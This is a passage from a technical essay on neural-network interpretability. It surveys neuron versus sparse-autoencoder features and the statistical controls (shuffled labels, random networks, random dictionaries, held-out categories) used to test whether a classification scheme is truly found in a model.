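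One objection is that a network can contain knowledge that no feature represents. A chess program can make only legal moves without having a feature for the rule about how knights move. Many small circuits, each suited to certain positions, could together produce the legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit and argued that some knowledge must be tacit. If a system could follow a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it, it would need a further rule for how to use that statement, and so on without end.

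A second problem is that some features may have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. A program that repeats a step five times has to count the repetitions. If a network did something similar, the feature for the count would be active on texts with nothing in common, so no scheme for classifying texts would lead to it. Only someone who had already worked out the procedure could interpret the feature.

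These arguments show that a network could work without a feature for everything it knows, but not how often this happens. The missing London boroughs, for example, may be absent because the SAE was too small to include them, because Claude identifies them by combining broader features, or because its knowledge of them is tacit. Finding latents for them in a larger SAE would not settle which explanation is right, because a large SAE might build a latent for each borough out of broader features, as in the example of the blue squares.

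Peng and colleagues' theory is a weaker and more defensible version of the hypothesis, in which activations must consist of atoms but the atoms needn't be understandable. They find it surprising that so many latents are understandable, and suggest that people and networks may both tend to use descriptions that involve a few concepts at a time.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. In several studies from 2026, researchers argue that this was partly a mistake. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. If researchers can use neurons instead, the instability of SAEs matters much less, because a trained network has the same neurons whoever examines it.

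Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative range of a neuron's activations) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single function. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

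Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so it has no property in common with the first pattern. Someone who examined only the finished network could describe the neuron with OR, as "iy" or "do it yourself", but the formula would look arbitrary. The connection would be visible in copies of the network saved during training.

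In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A scheme for classifying inputs would put these under computer security and religion. But the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, so a scheme for classifying outputs needs only one category. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

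*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, all from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A language model used these descriptions to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. At high activations, the simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could.

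*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by inneratom-ai, extends the test of sparsity to 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the increase in error, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction in full could therefore become harder even if every neuron is easy to describe. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

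A learned feature can have a clear function without belonging to a systematic set. A neuron for the *Titanic* is easy to describe, but it doesn't imply that the network also has a neuron for the *Lusitania*. If Cammarata is right, researchers will have less trouble naming what they find. To use a classification scheme to find more features, they would still need to show that they can predict unknown neurons from known ones.

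### When a scheme should apply

Three conditions probably make features more systematic, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Condition | What studies have demonstrated | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The categories are common | SAEs usually have latents for common concepts and miss rare ones | Networks themselves represent common concepts more regularly |
| The attributes act independently | Additive structure follows mathematically in idealised word embeddings and in CLIP's text vectors | The same condition explains where addition succeeds inside large language models |
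| The network has to handle new combinations | Additive structure follows mathematically for an idealised image network | Ordinary training on varied data is enough to produce it |

The first condition is the easiest to check. Before treating an empty cell as a gap, a researcher can count how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text and compare that frequency with 1/N. If the frequency is well above this threshold, a missing latent is informative. If it is far below, the missing latent is not evidence either way, and a probe or an average over many examples would be a better test.

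Independence is harder to judge because it depends on how people write about the attributes, not just how they are defined. "Elder" and "brother" are separate by definition, but they interact in texts about inheritance. Counting the words that occur near each combination gives a rough warning of such interactions, but it can't rule out ones that arise within the network.

The third condition most plausibly explains why some networks reuse features and others don't. A network trained on only a few combinations can store each one separately, as the network trained on a single skull could. When there are thousands of combinations, some of them new, representing the parts takes less capacity. Arithmetic fits this explanation less well. There are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, far more than a model is likely to have memorised, yet language models still seem to rely on narrow heuristics.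 The need to handle new cases may lead a network to reuse features without making it divide the problem as people do.

A direct test would be to train identical networks on 10%, 50% and 90% of the cells in a large grid and measure the interaction terms in each. If the conjecture is right, then as the share of training cells grows, the interactions should shrink and predictions for the cells left out of training should improve.

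## Testing whether a structure was found or imposed

A classification scheme can appear to fit a network that does not use it. A flexible probe can learn almost any set of labels, a search through millions of formulas will find some that match by chance, and a method that must assign a label will assign one even if none applies. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the whole procedure on something that lacks the structure, such as shuffled labels or an untrained network. The real result supports the scheme only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

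### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes for the language model ELMo in this way. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be an adverb and "run" always a conjunction. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

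| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe learned random labels almost as well as real part-of-speech tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made the result much more informative. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

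Selectivity can also change a conclusion. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

Later studies criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the control task differs from part-of-speech tagging in more than having meaningless tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest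 for comparing different probes on the same activations.

A good control also leaves any known shortcut in place. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which of a model's internal states will succeed at a task. Some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

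The equivalent control for a hierarchy or a grid is to shuffle items among the categories while keeping the scheme's shape. The nonsense categories that produced right angles in Gemma were this kind of control.

### Interpretable latents from random networks

An SAE is trained without labels, so researchers can't test it by shuffling them, but they can remove what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting models. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to pick out the tokens that activate the latent.

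For the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network still responds similarly to each occurrence of a word, which is probably enough for an SAE to form a latent for that word. Such latents are easy to describe.

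Heap and colleagues could tell the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, the latents' activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens.

Some earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Descriptions of latents scored better for trained one-layer language models, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models. Simon and Zou's protein model with shuffled weights fits both sets of results because its latents matched single types of amino acid but no biological category. A comparison with a random network therefore matters most when a scheme's categories are close to the raw input, such as words,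 letters or amino acids.

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They studied Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, each latent added a fixed, random direction to the reconstruction. In another, the directions that detect when a latent should be active were fixed and random instead. In a third, the reconstruction directions started at random values and could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

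| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction directions near random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction directions random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detection directions random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output without affecting others, for example setting Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as the language Parisians speak. The version with near-random directions did this as well as the fully trained SAE, and its latents were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90).

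These latents were less random than "near random" suggests, however. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latents could still align with features far better than chance. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. No single random version matched the trained SAE on every measure.

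Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. A researcher who finds a latent for a category in a scheme should therefore check whether it matches the category better than the best match in a random dictionary of the same size.

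Trained SAEs sometimes clearly outperform random directions. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, SAE latents were more interpretable than an equal number of random directions. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a network trained on people's disease histories, random directions scored better than the SAE on some measures of how selectively they respond. But the random directions left 67% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE.

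### Two million chances to fit

A formula search gives chance even more opportunities. With 1,000 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), the number of two-term formulas is

1,000 × 999 × 3 = 2,997,000.

About two million of these are distinct, because the order of the terms doesn't matter for AND and OR. Allowing three terms adds almost nine billion, by La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule.

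Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 20 pictures, and every formula also picks out 10 of the 20 at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 pictures from 20, so a given formula has one chance in 184,756 of matching the neuron perfectly. Among 1,000 single concepts, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 0.5%. Among two million formulas, we should expect about 11 perfect matches by chance alone. Real formulas overlap and cover different numbers of pictures, so this is only a rough guide.

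With 40 pictures instead of 20, accidental perfect matches would almost disappear. But real matches are far from perfect. The ten-term formulas that Mu and Andreas found had an average IoU of 0.099, and the question is how high the best score would be for a neuron unrelated to the concepts. A researcher can estimate this in four steps:

1. Keep the neuron's activation maps, but assign them to the wrong pictures.
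2. Run the entire search again, with the same vocabulary and maximum length.
3. Record the best score.
4. Repeat this 99 times with different assignments.

The probability that the real score exceeds all 99 shuffled scores by chance is 1%. For example, a formula with an IoU of 0.09 would be convincing if the best shuffled scores lay between 0.03 and 0.05, but not if they lay between 0.08 and 0.10.

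The shuffle should move whole activation maps between pictures. Shuffling individual pixels would break the neuron's compact patches of activity into scattered dots, which few concepts could match, so almost any real formula would look significant. Moving whole maps also preserves overlap that comes from position alone. For example, a neuron that always fires at the top of a picture will overlap with "sky" even when its maps are on the wrong pictures.

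La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, which have no learned features to find, and it still returned labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". In a trained ResNet-18, the same default labels appeared for 93% of the weakest activation ranges and none of the strongest. Yet the weakest ranges had a higher average IoU than the strongest, 0.27 against 0.09. Much of this difference is due to region size, because two unrelated regions that each cover half of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.33, while two that each cover 0.5% have an IoU of about 0.0025.

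Some methods instead attach a probability to each label. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) tests whether a neuron's activations differ between inputs with and without a concept. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated concepts would pass by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter when more concepts are tested.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) provides a formula that makes this easy. It measures how unusual a neuron's match with each concept is compared with other neurons' matches, and defines selectivity as one concept's share of the total over all C concepts. (This differs from the selectivity of a probe.) If neurons and concepts are unrelated, then

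P(selectivity ≥ s) = (1 − s)^(C − 1).

With 1,000 concepts, the average selectivity is 0.001. A concept chosen beforehand has about a 0.004% chance of reaching 0.01, but the best of the 1,000 has about a 4% chance. This calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, which is wrong for pairs such as "tree" and "forest".

### Labels forced onto features

A label can score higher than every label found by searching shuffled data and still be wrong, because the search always returns a label, even when the scheme lacks the right one. For example, the sports-ground neuron that Mu and Andreas studied responds to bullrings, so the label "bullring" would probably pass this test even though it is too narrow.

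Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label by giving it to an image generator. They compare the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with those on a varied set of ordinary photographs, using

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the ordinary one.

A meaningless label would get an AUC of 0.5. Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons of ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known, and found that correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. When they evaluated existing labelling methods, labels were generally less accurate for lower layers, where ordinary vocabularies have the fewest suitable terms.

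*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses photographs from a web search instead and confirms a label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron. For one neuron labelled "cross walk", 88.7% did.

Both tests start with the label, so neither would show that "bullring" is wrong. The researcher also has to collect the pictures that activate the neuron and check whether the label applies to them. These would include tennis courts and baseball fields, which are not bullrings.

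*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scoring methods can detect a concept that is too narrow or too broad. It deletes some of the concept's labels at random or adds random ones, and a good score should fall in either case. Detection accuracy, the share of the labelled area on which the neuron fires, fails the deletion test because that share stays about the same. Activation coverage, the share of the neuron's activity that the label covers, fails the addition test because extra labels can never reduce it. IoU passes both tests. If a neuron matches a concept perfectly, halving or doubling the labelled area lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

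A method that writes free descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list can still give a neuron a label that fits poorly. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that when GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting the neuron's activity. A method should be able to return no label when the best score is low. Unlabelled neurons would then be treated as candidates for unnamed features instead of being mislabelled as examples of named ones.

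### Hiding categories and searching for them

These controls can show that a fit is not an accident, but not that a scheme helps anyone discover something. A more direct test is to hide some categories and try to recover them:

1. Remove some categories from the scheme at random, along with all their labels.
2. Use the remaining categories to predict where the hidden features are or when they should be active, and write the predictions down.
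3. Search for the hidden features in the order the predictions suggest.
4. Search the same network without the scheme, with the same amount of effort.
5. Change the activations along whatever the searches find, and check whether the network's output changes as predicted.

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid all the categories and tested a search that used no classification scheme. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on DINOv3, an image network that also learned without labels. For each of 150 object classes in a set of annotated photographs, they used some of the labels to choose the best latent, then tested it on other photographs. They counted a class as found if the latent's average precision was at least 0.3, where 1 means that the latent ranks every patch of the class above every other patch.

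| Method | Classes found | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% | 62% |
| Principal components | 7.9% | 35% |
| Ordinary SAE | 41.7% | 46% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 45.0% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE gave the least accurate reconstruction but found the most classes, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to how many classes an SAE will find. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on 56,300 pictures of fish and tested it on 4,600 others. It found nine of ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, but the latents for rare parts were less reliable than those for common ones.

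The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because they provided 16,384 candidates for each class and the principal components provided at most 1,024. The k-means method also had 16,384 clusters, but it assigned each patch to only one. A random dictionary would have been another useful comparison. Stevens and colleagues also used the labels to choose the latents, so the result shows that the dictionary contained a latent for the dorsal fin. It doesn't show that a biologist who had never heard of dorsal fins would have noticed that latent. Stevens and colleagues describe the work as validating a tool for discovery rather than making a discovery.

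Two studies from earlier sections supply the steps that involve prediction:

| | Guo and colleagues | Lei and Cooper | Stevens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hid | One combination of attributes at a time | One chemical element at a time | All the labels |
| How they searched | Added the attributes' vectors | Used the element's place on a spiral | Trained an SAE |
| Comparison | Shuffled labels | Shuffled spirals | Clusters and principal components |
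| Intervention | No | Yes | No |

Lei and Cooper's experiment comes closest to the full test because they inserted the predicted activations into the model and checked its answers. The experiment lacks a comparison with an equally thorough search that ignores the periodic table.

Artificial data would be a good first test for the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses activations built from 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. A researcher could hide one child in each family and look for latents that are active when the parent is active and the known children are not. The features have random directions, so this would measure how much a hierarchy helps when it gives no information about their directions.

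The last step needs its own control, because a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the network uses a particular latent. The near-random SAE matched the trained one at editing facts. Chanin also found that SAEs scored lower on two standard latent-removal benchmarks the longer they trained, at least when the tests removed 500 latents at a time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to the matching latent in an SAE trained from another seed, and uses shuffled matches as a control. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs did.

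Even a well-controlled intervention can't always show whether a structure was found or imposed. Intervening on AlignSAE's slots changed GPT-2's answers, even though training had forced the SAE to give each relation its own slot. A search for a truth feature could also find a sentiment feature that passes the same kind of test. Correct predictions about categories withheld from the method are more persuasive, because the method wasn't trained to produce them.

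The test has a bias that is hard to remove, because people have already named the hidden categories, and they tend to name things that are common and easy to notice. Unnamed features may be rarer and less regular, so a scheme's success on hidden categories probably overstates how well it would find unnamed ones.

### Can an inaccurate scheme still be useful?

A scheme that fits a network imperfectly could still be worth using if it shortens the search. The researcher would use it only to choose which latents to examine first, and would then test each one separately. A wrong prediction would waste some time but would not necessarily lead to a false conclusion.

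La Rosa and colleagues offer a precedent for using an imperfect guide to narrow a search. When searching for formulas, they use a quick estimate of each formula's IoU to decide which ones to score exactly. The estimates are often wrong, but they reduced the average number of exact scores from 39,656 to 129 per neuron, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes. The estimate never falls below the true score, so the search can't discard the best formula among its candidates. A classification scheme offers no such guarantee, and may direct attention away from features that don't fit it every time it is used.

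To find out whether a scheme saves work, a researcher could measure

gain = (latents read per confirmed feature without the scheme) / (latents read per confirmed feature with it).

Suppose a researcher finds 20 unnamed features by reading 1,000 latents in random order, and 50 by reading the 1,000 that the scheme ranks highest. The scheme reduces the reading per feature from 50 latents to 20, a 2.5-fold gain. If preparing the scheme takes as long as reading 2,000 latents, it saves time overall once the researcher has found about 67 features, provided that both rates stay the same.

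Some schemes can give only a small gain. Swiss-Prot matched fewer than a fifth of the protein latents, so setting the matched latents aside would give a gain of less than 1.25, even if every unnamed feature were among the rest.

Random order is also a weak baseline. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents roughly from general to specific, and Stevens and colleagues noticed that the early ones tended to be more interesting, so a scheme should beat that order too. The people judging the latents should not know which search produced each one, since someone who expects to find a missing kind of sibling is more likely to see one.

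The gain does not show which features the scheme misses. To find out, the researcher can check how many of the 20 features from the random search are also among the scheme's top 1,000. If only two are, the scheme is fast but covers a narrow range, and it makes sense to spend part of the reading time on randomly chosen latents.
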